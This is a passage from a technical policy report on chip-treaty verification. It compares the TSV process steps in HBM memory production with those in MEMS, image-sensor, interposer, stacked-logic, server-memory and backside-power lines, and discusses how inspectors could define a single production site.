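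The difference in wafer size may not last. Clarke, in *Rogue Valley Microdevices confirms 300mm MEMS fab in Florida*, reports plans for a plant that could process 21,000 wafers a month. Gomez (2024) lists TSVs among the plant's planned services, and Rogue Valley Microdevices planned to take MEMS orders from the third quarter of 2026. Such plants don't always open on schedule. Microwave Journal's *Silex Announces the First Pure-Play MEMS 12 in. Wafer Fab* (2024) reported a 300 mm MEMS plant, but two years later Silex listed only its 200 mm plant in Sweden. If 300 mm MEMS plants become common, inspectors will have to rely more on via dimensions.

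### What a MEMS declaration would explain

If a company tells inspectors that it bought a deep etcher to make sensors, that claim would also explain oxide furnaces, sputtering machines, permanent wafer bonders and grinders at an independent sensor plant. Copper plating needs a more specific explanation, such as a drawing of a product with wide copper vias. A machine that releases moving parts with hydrofluoric acid vapour would support the claim, since HBM has no moving parts.

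A plant that is changing its business can also buy such tools for innocent reasons. Evertiq's *Pennsylvania backs Silex’s US fab with loan and grant* (2026) reports that Silex is converting a 200 mm chip plant in Pennsylvania to MEMS. Deep etchers arriving there would look much like the start of an HBM conversion, except that the wafers are the wrong size. A list of Silex's products could also soon be out of date, because they change often. Development projects brought in 51 per cent of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to Silex Microsystems' *Interim report January-June 2026* (2026).

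A claim to be running a MEMS line would be much less believable at a DRAM fab. Gomez says MEMS often uses materials that ordinary chip lines can't tolerate, which makes it "nearly impossible" to run both in one facility. That is too strong as a general rule, because the Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap describes several sensors built on the same wafer as their circuits. But a DRAM maker that claimed to have added a MEMS line should be able to show its sensors, customers and precautions against contamination.

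Sensor production would not normally explain any of these findings:

- **Narrow copper vias on 300 mm wafers.** Teledyne DALSA makes vias 5 µm wide, but on 200 mm wafers.
- **Copper filling between the transistors and the upper wiring.** MEMS makers mostly form vias before the sensor or after bonding.
- **Temporary bonding followed by thinning to 50 µm or less.** Most MEMS wafers with vias stay several times thicker or remain permanently bonded to another wafer.
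- **A backside etch that leaves copper tips protruding.** Silicon and polysilicon vias have no copper tips, and a via cut after thinning needs no reveal.

The copper reveal is the hardest of these steps to explain, but an inspector should still ask what the product is. Atomica's smaller copper via is only 50 µm deep, and a customer who orders it may need a thin wafer and a reveal for something other than memory.

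## Steps that image-sensor lines lack

Image-sensor lines are harder than MEMS lines to distinguish from memory-stacking lines. Image sensors were among the first products to use TSVs, according to *Integration Aspects of the Implementation of Through Silicon Vias (TSV)*, and Toshiba was selling sensors with vias cut from the back of the wafer by 2007, according to Garrou's *CMOS image sensor update*. Wafer size doesn't help an inspector tell the lines apart, because STMicroelectronics makes its sensors on 300 mm wafers at Crolles, France. Sensor makers also plate copper, and they thin silicon further than HBM makers do. Some of them stack DRAM.

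An image sensor has millions of pixels, each with a photodiode that turns light into electric charge, and circuits that read out the charge. An inspector would find different process steps at a sensor plant depending on the product. A packaging company may cut vias only to connect a finished sensor to a circuit board. A fab that makes back-illuminated sensors thins the wafer to a few micrometres so light can enter from behind. A maker of stacked sensors joins the pixels to a separate logic chip, and sometimes to memory.

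### Vias in the package

Camera chips have a microscopic lens over each pixel. The lenses are too fragile to clean, so packaging companies start by covering them with glass, as Semiconductor Digest's *Wafer level packaging of image sensors* explains. The glass also covers the metal pads that connect the chip to the outside, so the packager has to reach the pads from behind, through the silicon.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Reliable, High Performance WLCSP for BSI CMOS Image Sensor*, describe the whole process for a car camera on 300 mm wafers. They glue the glass on permanently, grind the silicon to 160 µm and etch away another 10 µm to remove grinding damage before making the vias. One etch cuts a sloping trench 100 µm deep, and a second cuts tapered holes in the trench floor. The holes are 86 µm wide at the top, 52 µm wide at the bottom and 51 µm deep, so their aspect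 ratio is between 0.6 and 1, depending on where one measures the width. Both etches remove silicon sideways as well as downward, so this line doesn't need an etcher that can run the Bosch process.

The liner is silicon dioxide, as in HBM. Zhou and colleagues deposit it at 180 °C because the lenses can't withstand hours above 200 °C, then spray about 6 µm of polymer over it. Packagers of consumer cameras generally use polymer alone, so their lines may have no oxide step.

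A sputtering machine then adds 0.3 µm of titanium and 0.5 µm of copper, and a plating machine thickens the copper to about 3 µm. This lines the hole without filling it. The same copper layer forms the wiring on the back of the chip, and a wet etch removes the copper between the wires. The process has no CMP step, and it has no reveal step because the vias are cut after thinning.

The chip has 56 pads in about 30 square millimetres. With one via per pad, that is fewer than two vias per square millimetre, compared with about 140 on an HBM4 die. Leib, Bieck and colleagues (2010) report the same general approach in *Tapered Through-Silicon-Via Interconnects for Wafer-Level Packaging of Sensor Devices*, so the tapered hole is not unique to one company.

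Some packagers use a process closer to the TSV module. Motoyoshi (2009), in *Through-Silicon Via (TSV)*, describes straight holes 60 µm wide and 100 µm deep, which the maker fills with conductive material. The wafer sits on a handle wafer during this work, which the maker later replaces with the cover glass. An inspector could therefore find filled vias and a removable carrier at a sensor packager. But each of these vias has nearly 300 times the volume of a via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, so measuring one on a microscope image would distinguish the two types.

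Counting machines could also mislead the inspector, because a line with fewer machines than expected may still perform every step. *Integration Aspects of the Implementation of Through Silicon Vias (TSV)* describes an SPTS system for sensor makers that combines several via-forming processes on one platform.

### A support wafer that stays

In the oldest sensor design, light passes between the metal wires to reach the photodiodes. A back-illuminated sensor receives light through the opposite face, so its maker has to remove nearly all the silicon there. Semiconductor Digest's *Back-side illumination, wafer-scale optics drive 2X-5X jump in CMOS image sensor performance* gives a typical sequence. The fab makes the photodiodes, bonds the wafer to a silicon or glass support, grinds it to 40 to 50 µm, polishes it and etches it down to a stop layer at 5 µm.

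The grinder therefore leaves the wafer about as thick as an HBM die. The fab then removes most of the remaining silicon, leaving a layer about one-sixth as thick as the 30 µm dies in SK hynix's 16-high stack.

The stop layer makes the final etch easier to control than a via reveal. *Doping selective etching of silicon for wafer thinning* describes a mixture of hydrofluoric, nitric and acetic acids whose etching almost stops when it reaches silicon with a different doping level. The selectivity is more than 90 to 1, so the operator doesn't have to time the etch exactly or watch for copper. SSEC's machine for exposing vias also starts with hydrofluoric and nitric acids, so a plant's acid purchases would be poor evidence of which process it runs.

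A back-illuminated sensor doesn't inherently need TSVs, so a basic line can lack the via etch and every later step that lines or fills a via. Its owner may still have a deep silicon etcher for making the deep isolation trenches that keep light and charge from leaking between pixels. Fontaine (2019) includes these trenches among the features of modern sensors in *The State-of-the-Art of Smartphone Imagers*, a survey of phone cameras that the analysis firm TechInsights had taken apart.

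The clearest difference from HBM is in how the fab supports the thin wafer. Makers of telescope detectors once thinned only the middle of each chip and left a thick frame around it, according to *High Efficiency UV/Optical/NIR Detectors for Large Aperture Telescopes and UV Explorer Missions* (2016). The membranes were sometimes only 5 µm thick and broke easily. Direct oxide bonding, a major improvement, joins two very flat, plasma-treated wafers through the forces between their surface molecules. The second wafer protects the circuits and supports the thin silicon through all the remaining steps.

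An image sensor's support can stay attached because light enters through the opposite face, and the electrical contacts can come out there too. An HBM die in the middle of a stack needs contacts on both faces, so its carrier has to come off. The sensor's permanent oxide bond requires no releasable glue or separating machine, and it can withstand hotter processing than the glue can.

*Process integration for backside illuminated image sensor stacked with Analog-to-Digital Conversion chip* describes an exception, a research sensor that had no TSVs but started on a temporary silicon carrier. The researchers thinned the sensor to less than 10 µm, bonded glass permanently to its back and removed the carrier from its front. They wanted the front free for copper-tin bumps to another chip, so they needed a carrier for much the same reason as an HBM maker does. A temporary bonder at a sensor fab is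 therefore a reason to ask which product needs contacts on both faces, but that product may be harmless.

### Pixels on top of logic

Once a sensor has a permanent support wafer, the maker can put useful circuits in that wafer. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development of Stacked CMOS Image Sensor* dates Sony's version to 2012. *Evolution of Stack Architecture and Interconnect Technology for Detector Array Chips* (2026) reports that in an early Sony chip, the vias stood beside the circuits that control the rows and columns of pixels, and there were about as many vias as control signals.

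An image-sensor fab bonds the pixel wafer face to face with the logic wafer, thins the pixel wafer and then etches vias through it to the logic wafer. This via-last process needs no temporary carrier because the logic wafer permanently supports the pixel wafer, and no via-reveal step because the vias are etched after thinning. The etch is also much shallower than in HBM because so little silicon is left.

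Companies connect the pixel and logic chips in different ways. Sony's first stacked sensors used pairs of vias, one ending in the pixel wiring and the other in the logic chip, joined by metal across the top. Sony later changed to single vias. Fontaine reports that Samsung prefers vias filled with tungsten, which chipmakers normally deposit from a gas. A line that fills its vias with tungsten doesn't need to plate copper into them.

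Spacing is a poor test, because sensor vias are much closer together than those in HBM. The tightest spacing Fontaine knew of in 2019 was 4 µm, in a sensor made by TSMC, compared with about 40 µm in HBM. Bumps don't distinguish the products either. Oike's 2021 slides on Sony's sensors list a large-format sensor with 38,000 small bumps spaced 40 µm apart.

Sony then began replacing the vias between its chips with hybrid bonds between copper pads. Garrou describes a Sony sensor from the Samsung Galaxy S7 whose pads, beneath the pixels, are 3 µm wide and 6 µm apart. By 2019, Fontaine had found a spacing of 3.1 µm.

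To make the pads, a fab etches shallow recesses in the top layer of oxide on each wafer, adds a barrier and seed, plates copper into the recesses and polishes away the excess. The oxide surfaces stick when the fab presses the wafers together. Heat then makes the copper expand until the pads meet and fuse. Solid copper can't fill small gaps between uneven surfaces the way solder can, and a high spot in the oxide can hold the wafers apart. The surfaces therefore have to be flat to within a few nanometres, as *Evaluation of polymer-metal-hybrid bonded wafer-stacks and sensor wafers* (2026) notes. To avoid this requirement, Fraunhofer IZM, a German research institute, developed a version that bonds polymer instead of oxide.

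Hybrid bonding therefore gives a sensor maker another reason to plate copper and requires very fine CMP. Sony's sensor in the Galaxy S7 already had five layers of copper wiring, so the plating machines were probably not new to its fab. Switching to hybrid bonding made the line's equipment list look more like that of an HBM line, even though copper pads had replaced the arrays of TSVs, so an inspector who counted types of machine would have become more suspicious. The inspector could tell the difference from the plating recipe, because filling a shallow recess doesn't require the long bottom-up fill of a deep via.

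### DRAM inside a camera chip

Sony's IMX400, which appeared in phones in 2017, is a counterexample to any simple test for stacked memory because it has a layer of DRAM between its pixels and its logic. The pixels can produce 120 full images a second, faster than the connection to the phone can carry them, so the DRAM holds the images until they can be sent.

WikiChip's *IEDM 2017* gives the order of the steps:

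1. Sony bonds a finished DRAM wafer face to face with a finished logic wafer.
2. It thins the DRAM wafer to 3 µm.
3. It makes TSVs and wiring that connect the DRAM to the logic.
4. It bonds the pixel wafer on top, thins it and makes a second set of TSVs.

The finished chip has more than 35,000 TSVs, of which about 20,000 connect the DRAM to the logic. That is about as many as SK hynix lists for an HBM4 die. The pixels cover only 29 square millimetres, so the vias are probably packed more densely than in HBM4. An inspector who knew only that a plant was thinning DRAM and making 20,000 vias in each chip might well conclude that it was making HBM.

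Sony's process differs from HBM production in via depth and the order of the steps. The narrowest vias are 2.5 µm wide, close to the width of HBM vias, but they pass through only 3 µm of silicon. Even counting the wiring and insulation they also pass through, they are much shallower than HBM vias. Sony cuts them after thinning the silicon, so they are never buried, and the logic wafer holds the DRAM permanently.

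James (2017), who examined the chip for TechInsights, concluded that its DRAM was a custom design because it also contained circuits to drive the rows of pixels. The DRAM stores 1 gigabit, or at most 0.035 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.16 in SK hynix's HBM3. A maker would need 640 of these layers to match the HBM capacity of one H100.

Fontaine (2018) found an LPDDR4 DRAM chip, a standard type of phone memory, in Samsung's three-layer sensor for the Galaxy S9. Samsung gives the chip's capacity as 2 gigabits. The DRAM sits face down on the back of the logic chip, and a deep, narrow via runs through the logic chip to the circuits on its front. Samsung added wiring and bump contacts to the DRAM, but the design doesn't need TSVs in the DRAM.

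How much weight an inspector should give to a sensor declaration at a DRAM fab depends largely on these two products. Sony's DRAM wafer gets its vias after bonding, and Samsung's DRAM doesn't need any. A DRAM fab could supply DRAM for either product without owning a via etcher, so a claim that it makes memory for cameras would not explain a TSV module there. The same claim could be true at a sensor plant that receives DRAM wafers, so the inspector would need to check how many memory layers go into each chip and whether a pixel layer follows them.

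### The closest lines

Samsung's DRAM sensor may be the closest commercial match to the full module. Samsung could have made the deep via through the logic chip before thinning it, which would require a reveal step to expose the via later, or cut the via from the back after thinning. Fontaine doesn't report which. Light must enter one outer face of the pixel-and-logic stack while the DRAM attaches to the other, so Samsung may also have used a temporary carrier to work on both. Even if Samsung used both a reveal and a carrier, the deep vias would be in logic wafers, and the plant would have no reason to put them in DRAM.

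*Three-dimensional hybrid bonding integration challenges and solutions toward multi-wafer stacking* (2020) describes a research process that comes very close to the full sequence. Arnaud, Karam and colleagues developed it at the French institute CEA-Leti to join three 300 mm wafers with hybrid bonds and copper vias. Each via is 1 µm wide and 10 µm deep, so the etch would meet the 10:1 limit in the US export rule. The process also has a titanium-based barrier, a solid copper fill and CMP, but it is via-last and has no reveal step.

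The table compares how these processes treat the vias. "Likely" marks steps that a metal via normally needs but that the teardowns of Sony's sensor don't describe.

| Step | Zhou and colleagues, packaged | Basic back-illuminated | Sony, with DRAM | Arnaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep etch | Changed: wide, tapered holes | Not needed for vias | Changed: very shallow | Present: 1 × 10 µm |
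| Oxide liner | Present, with polymer | Absent | Likely | Likely |
| Barrier and seed | Present | Absent | Likely | Barrier present, seed likely |
| Copper plating | Changed: lines the hole | Absent | Likely | Present: fills the hole |
| Copper polishing | Absent | Absent | Likely | Present |
| Backside reveal | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Temporary carrier | Absent | Usually absent | Not needed | Not needed |

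The reveal and the temporary carrier are the best evidence against an image-sensor explanation. Copper plating and CMP are much weaker evidence, particularly at fabs that use hybrid bonding. However, most published teardowns of sensors with DRAM date from 2017 to 2019, and a newer product could use a different process.

A sensor line might also be able to make stacked memory without adding the missing steps. Its owner could bond one DRAM wafer to another, thin it, cut the vias and repeat. The SAIMEMORY design, whose DRAM layers are about as thin as Sony's, shows that developers take such memory seriously. Yield would be an obstacle, because bonding whole wafers joins good dies to bad ones. If 95 per cent of the dies on every wafer worked and bonding damaged none, 86 per cent of three-layer stacks would work, but only 51 per cent of stacks with twelve memory layers and a base layer would.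 A government that wanted a small secret supply might accept that loss.

Commercial memory could move in the same direction. *Sony and imec unveil high-density backside connectivity module* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2026) describes a process that bonds and thins the wafer before making the vias. Its developers present it as an alternative to via-middle and name DRAM as a possible use, because the vias can pass through up to 0.5 µm of remaining silicon. They report that its connections have a third of the resistance of comparable via-middle ones. If HBM makers adopted such a process, the absence of a reveal line would no longer be evidence that a plant wasn't making HBM.

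## Production lines that run every step without making HBM

Makers of silicon interposers, stacked processors and high-capacity server memory routinely expose buried copper from the back of a wafer, which most MEMS and image-sensor makers never do. They use 300 mm wafers, as HBM makers do. Their production lines are the main reason to doubt that few lines outside HBM have every step.

### Silicon interposers

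*Heterogeneous 2.5D integration on through silicon interposer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes an interposer process that includes the whole TSV module, from the Bosch etch to thinning and backside finishing on a temporary carrier.

The main difference from HBM is the size of the vias. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep widely accepted for interposers, at least twice the width and depth of those in HBM. A passive interposer also has no transistors, so its maker can grow the liner in a furnace too hot for memory wafers. A furnace recipe for via liners would therefore be evidence against HBM production. But these are differences in recipe, and the owner could change most of them without buying another type of machine.

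Interposer production is large and growing. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC calls its version chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. TSMC's *CoWoS* dates volume production to 2012, for Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report, estimates capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk of further rapid growth.

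These figures overstate the number of wafers with TSVs. One version of CoWoS replaces the silicon interposer with polymer and copper wiring, and another uses small silicon bridges where the chips need dense connections. Patel, Xie and Koch say in *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* (2024) that some customers chose the polymer version to avoid the cost of TSVs. CoWoS could therefore keep growing without a matching increase in TSV production.

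Intel also makes interposers in high volume. Its *Foveros 2.5D packaging technology enables complex chip designs* (2025) describes a passive base die with TSVs, on which the company mounts several smaller dies. Packaging companies do part of the same work. Amkor thins wafers that arrive with buried vias, reveals the copper and adds contacts to the back, but it doesn't form the vias.

### Stacked processors

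The American chip designer AMD sells processors with an extra die of cache, the fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to reuse soon. The cache is static random-access memory (SRAM), which stores each bit in a small group of transistors and needs no capacitor.

TSMC's process for joining the two dies closely resembles HBM production. WikiChip Fuse's *AMD 3D Stacks SRAM Bumplessly* inferred from AMD's announcement that TSMC mounts the processor wafer on a carrier, thins the wafer until the vias are exposed, and forms copper pads on its back. Chip Scale Review (2022) confirms that thinning exposes the vias. TSMC then places the cache die face down on the pads and joins the two dies by hybrid bonding, which uses no solder.

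Even the vias are about the same size as those in HBM. Semiconductor Digest reports that the analysis firm TechInsights examined a Ryzen 5950X, an AMD desktop processor, and found via-middle TSVs that it judged to be about 2.5 µm wide. With an aspect ratio of 10, they would be 25 µm deep, like the shallowest vias in HBM. The die had about 23,000 of them, compared with more than 20,000 on an HBM4 die, so an inspector who only counted vias could easily mistake one product for the other. The spacing does differ, since the Ryzen's vias were 17 µm apart, less than half the spacing in HBM.

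The wafers themselves are easier to tell from HBM wafers, because they have processor circuits and no DRAM capacitors. Stacked cache also holds too little data to replace HBM. The first-generation cache die held 64 megabytes, according to a design paper cited in *2nd Generation 3D V-Cache Enablement* (Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues, 2024). Matching the 80 gigabytes in one Nvidia H100 would take 1,250 such dies.

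Stacked logic is less common than interposers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* says that customers have adopted TSMC's stacking technology less widely than CoWoS. AMD is among the users, and Fujitsu plans volume production of a stacked server processor in 2027. Intel has a similar server product, Clearwater Forest. Its TSVs are in the base die, beneath the compute dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry Roadmap Update*.

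More logic fabs may soon need production lines for through-silicon vias (TSVs). TSMC did not expect to offer TSVs for its 3 nm process until around 2027, but it plans to offer them for its later A14 process a year after initial production begins. Intel (2026) plans to add vias for stacking to its 18A process, with early production in 2028.

Some designs will need fewer through-silicon vias (TSVs). If a manufacturer bonds two dies face to face, signals can cross directly between their wiring layers. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Broadcom's figures, this arrangement allows 14,000 signals per square millimetre, compared with 1,500 when signals must cross a die through TSVs. The stack still needs a connection to the outside, which TSVs in one of the dies can provide.

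### Server memory

High-capacity server memory is the closest match to HBM, because its makers run the TSV process on DRAM wafers. SK hynix's version stacks two or four dies. Micron (2026) announced in May that it had sent server developers samples of a 256-gigabyte module with TSV-connected dies. Evertiq's *Micron advances memory innovation with ultra-dense module for servers* (2026) describes a 512-gigabyte version. Micron expects to mass-produce the larger module in the second half of 2027, according to 박's *마이크론, 512GB 서버용 D램 공개…한 대에 최대 12TB* (2026).

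These stacks are probably still short. A large server module commonly has 32 memory packages for data, plus others for error correction. For the module to hold 512 gigabytes, each data package would need to hold 16 gigabytes, which four 32-gigabit dies could provide. HBM stacks have eight or more memory dies, so they need thinner silicon.

The dies also have different layouts. A memory chip in a server module typically has four or eight data connections, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048, so server dies should need far fewer vias and lose less area to them. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix's unstacked DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 85 per cent more than its HBM3. An inspector could look for this difference in the lithography masks or on a finished wafer, but not in the list of machines.

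Server memory stacked with through-silicon vias (TSVs) probably adds few sites to an inspector's list, since HBM makers also produce it. But it gives a DRAM fab a legitimate reason to own every tool in the TSV process. A treaty might therefore have to require registration of TSV server memory lines even if it allowed their products.

### Photonic chips and power from the back

Photonic chips send data as light and need electronic chips to control them. A manufacturer can connect the two through an interposer with TSVs or stack one on the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the interposer version for network equipment. TSMC's 2024 annual report describes a product that bonds an electronic chip onto a photonic one with the company's stacking technology.

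A photonic line could run every step if its maker buried copper vias and exposed them later. If the maker instead cut the vias after thinning, the line would not need a reveal step. The product is easy to recognise before packaging, because the wafer has channels for light and no memory cells. TSMC was still reporting development progress in 2024, so these lines are probably much rarer than interposer lines.

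Backside power delivery is a better-established reason to thin logic wafers. Processor makers normally run power and signals through the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer leaves more room for signals, but requires tiny vias through the thinned silicon.

Chip Scale Review (2021) describes a research process for making through-silicon vias. The researchers bonded the finished wafer face down to a carrier, ground it to 50 µm, then polished and etched it until only 0.5 µm of silicon was left. They cut vias 0.18 by 0.25 µm across through this layer and lined them with 0.01 µm of oxide. They then added a tantalum-based barrier and a seed layer, plated with copper and polished.

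The process therefore includes most types of step in the module, and grinding stops at about the thickness of an HBM die. But a via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep has roughly 50,000 times the volume of a via made in this process. These smaller vias have an aspect ratio below 3, and the researchers cut them after thinning, so they needed no reveal step.

Other versions change the order of the steps or the metal. Eric Beyne of imec told Semiconductor Engineering that a manufacturer can form the contacts from the front and then polish the silicon back to expose them. Some designs may use tungsten instead of copper, according to the article. An inspector could find a reveal step at such a plant, but the contacts would still be much smaller than HBM vias.

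Products with backside power were on sale by 2026. TechInsights' *Intel Core Ultra X7 358H Microprocessor* examines a PC processor with backside power in its computing die and a passive silicon interposer underneath. TrendForce's *Intel's Clearwater Forest Unveils 18A Backside Power at Hot Chips* (2025) reports that Intel planned to mass-produce its server version in 2026, with TSMC's equivalent technology to follow. A logic manufacturer can therefore have good reasons to own both kinds of via line.

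### Lines a chip treaty would want to find anyway

Some of these false alarms would still be useful to inspectors. An interposer line that mounts HBM beside AI processors doesn't make memory, but it is part of the AI-chip supply chain, and the MIRI draft covers packaging as well as fabrication.

Many interposer lines package server processors. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and that AI customers get priority, so orders for server processors have moved to similar lines at the packaging companies Amkor, ASE and SPIL. That makes a claim to be packaging ordinary processors more plausible from these companies than from TSMC. The claim still needs checking, because all six configurations in Amkor's 2023 brochure place HBM beside a processor.

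AMD uses stacked logic in both desktop processors and its MI300 series for AI. TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes HBM stacks of 12 memory dies from the MI300X, so a single package can contain TSVs from both a logic line and a memory line.

Server memory and photonic chips support AI data centres but are not part of the AI processor. Micron, for example, promotes its 256-gigabyte module for AI systems. A treaty that counted only AI chips could leave these products unrestricted, but its inspectors would still need to know where the production lines were. Intel's interposers for personal computers and AMD's desktop cache have the weakest connection to AI.

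### What turns a via line into a memory line

To make HBM, a company with a working TSV module also needs DRAM wafers, equipment to bond tall stacks, a way to test the stacks, and a logic die for the base.

DRAM wafers alone are poor evidence, because every DRAM fab has them. A DRAM wafer with filled copper vias is much stronger evidence than the complete set of machines. The filled vias show that someone has run the front-side steps, which is evidence of production and not just capability. The memory cells rule out interposers, processors and photonic chips. The wafer could still be for server memory, so the inspector has to examine the layout.

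Bonding the stacks takes more machine time than making the vias. With 640 dies per wafer, a plant handling 10,000 wafers a month would have to place up to 6.4 million dies. At five seconds per die, it would need about a dozen bonders running continuously, whereas two chambers could etch the vias. Logic and interposer makers also own bonders, so the number of memory layers in unfinished stacks is more informative than the presence of bonders. A stack of eight layers would be hard to explain as ordinary server memory.

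Testing matters because one bad die can ruin a whole stack. If 1 per cent of dies had a fault that earlier tests missed, 11 per cent of 12-high stacks would fail, and 15 per cent of 16-high ones. Test hardware built for 1,024 or 2,048 data connections would be strong evidence of HBM, since server memory uses far fewer. But a manufacturer could test the stacks elsewhere, or build a few without proper testing and accept the losses.

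The base die is the best evidence for distinguishing HBM from server memory. It connects an HBM stack to the processor, while in server stacks one of the DRAM dies usually handles the outside connection. An order for HBM base dies would therefore be hard to explain except as part of HBM production, but it could be small enough to miss. If the base and memory dies were the same size, one wafer of base dies would be enough for 12 wafers of memory in 12-high stacks, so a government could stockpile base dies in advance.

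A logic line that runs every TSV step could also be making HBM base dies, which are logic chips with TSVs. A foundry can therefore make part of an HBM stack without having any DRAM on the site.

The table compares the usual processes. "Some" means the need for the step depends on the product, and "rare" means only unusual lines need it. Most MEMS vias avoid copper, and sensor makers usually cut their vias after thinning or don't need any.

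| Step or feature | HBM | Server DRAM with TSVs | Silicon interposer | Stacked logic | Photonic with TSVs | Backside power | MEMS | Image sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep silicon etch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very shallow | Yes | Some |
| Oxide liner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some |
| Barrier and seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with copper | Some | Some |
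| Solid copper fill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Copper polishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Rare | Some |
| Temporary carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Rare | Rare |
| Backside reveal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Rare | Rare |
| DRAM wafers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Some |
| Eight or more memory layers | Yes | Not usually | No | No | No | No | No | No |
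| HBM stack testing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| HBM base die | Yes | No | No | Some make it | No | No | No | No |

As the table shows, interposers, stacked logic and server memory also use every step from etch to reveal. The full TSV sequence therefore helps to rule out most MEMS and sensor lines, but it can't distinguish HBM from those three products. Finding the sequence in use on DRAM wafers rules out interposers and stacked logic, leaving HBM and server memory.

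### Hybrid bonding and memory without buried vias

If HBM makers switch from solder bumps to hybrid bonding, they will still need to carry signals through each die, so the basic TSV module can stay the same. They would no longer need bumping tools or solder between the dies, but they would need hybrid bonders, plasma tools to prepare the surfaces and very precise polishing.

The bonding might also have to move to a cleaner building. Patel, Xie and Koch report that a particle 1 µm high can leave a gap 10 mm across between two bonded surfaces. They say hybrid bonding generally needs a cleanroom closer to a chip fab's than to a traditional packaging plant's, and that packaging companies have little experience with many of the tools. This would favour memory makers that do the bonding themselves. Finding hybrid bonders at a plant would still not show that it makes HBM, because makers of image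 sensors and flash memory already use hybrid bonding.

A change in the order of the steps would affect the list more. If HBM makers permanently bonded whole DRAM wafers and cut the vias after thinning, which layers as thin as SAIMEMORY's might allow, the list would no longer include the temporary carrier or the via reveal. The sign to look for would then be several DRAM layers in one bonded wafer.

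*China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) relays a South Korean report that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is turning to custom "3D DRAM" because US controls keep it from getting HBM tools. It isn't clear whether the custom DRAM could match HBM for running AI models, or how many of the chips would work.

The term "3D DRAM" can mean bonding DRAM to a logic chip or building several layers of memory cells on one wafer. Bonded DRAM may still need through-silicon vias, though possibly shallow ones. With layered cells, a fab could increase the capacity of each die without stacking dies, but the memory would still need a fast connection to the processor. An inspector would have to look for unusual DRAM cell structures and chips designed to sit directly on or beside a processor.

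Some stacked memory may not need TSVs. PC Gamer's *Going ham with RAM* describes a reported SK hynix product that alternates DRAM with flash memory and connects the layers with vertical wires. The product seems intended for small devices, and wires take up more room than TSVs, so it is unlikely to provide as many connections as HBM. A production line making it could stack DRAM without any of the TSV process steps.

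## Whether the steps must stand on one site

An inspector can recognise the full TSV module only by connecting its steps, which is easy if all the machines are in one building. But if a memory maker fills the vias in one city and exposes them in another, neither plant looks like a complete HBM line. Chip companies already divide work between plants for ordinary commercial reasons, so the inspector needs a definition of a site that fits how wafers move between plants.

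### What counts as one site

Co-location could mean any of four things:

| Boundary | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One cleanroom | Wafers can reach every machine without leaving filtered air | A DRAM fab with its own reveal line |
| Linked buildings | A bridge or track carries wafers between cleanrooms | Two fabs owned by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC |
| One campus | The buildings are on the same plot or neighbouring ones | A DRAM fab with a packaging company next door |
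| Exchanging firms | Plants at any distance work on the same wafers in turn | A foundry that sends interposer wafers to Amkor |

A company could evade the one-cleanroom test by putting its reveal line in a separate cleanroom next door. The widest boundary is much harder to evade, but it needs a strict definition of a wafer exchange, because nearly every chip company sends wafers to another company.

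A workable rule is to count two plants as one site if one performs a step of the TSV module on wafers that have already been through an earlier step at the other. Ownership and distance don't matter. A packaging company that grinds ordinary DRAM wafers for a nearby fab doesn't count as part of the fab's site, because those wafers have no through-silicon vias.

If two plants share a fence, an inspector has reason to look for evidence that they exchange wafers, but would still have to prove it. Shipping records could do that, as could the identification codes that chipmakers normally mark on each wafer. Half-finished wafers with the same die layout at both plants would be stronger evidence, since they are harder to falsify than paperwork.

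Watching the roads would do little to detect wafer shipments. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so a plant sending out 10,000 wafers a month would fill about 13 carriers a day. A month's wafers would weigh about 1.3 tonnes, and one van could move them.

### How memory makers divide the work

The three main HBM makers spread their work over several sites. SK hynix makes its HBM wafers in South Korea, but in April 2024 it announced an HBM packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, with production planned for 2028. Samsung makes DRAM at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek and packages HBM at Cheonan, where it agreed in November 2024 to add packaging lines. Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and in January 2025 it broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore.

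Packaging includes stacking the dies and may also include the reveal. In their article on HBM, Patel and colleagues count the reveal and the bumping as part of the front end, the industry's term for work on wafers in a fab. They treat only the later bonding and moulding as packaging. If the companies divide the work between their buildings the same way, the whole TSV module stays in the DRAM fab and only the stacking happens elsewhere. The companies don't generally publish where each backside step takes place, so an inspector would have to ask.

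| Arrangement | At the DRAM fab | At the packaging plant | Full module on one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | Etch to stacking | Nothing | Yes |
| Stacking elsewhere | Etch to reveal | Stacking | Yes |
| Reveal and stacking elsewhere | Etch to first polish, then wiring | Thinning, reveal and stacking | No |

The sequence is easiest to split between sites just before thinning, because a full-thickness wafer with buried vias is as sturdy as any other and fits in an ordinary carrier. A thinned wafer is more likely to crack when shipped a long way, even on its support.

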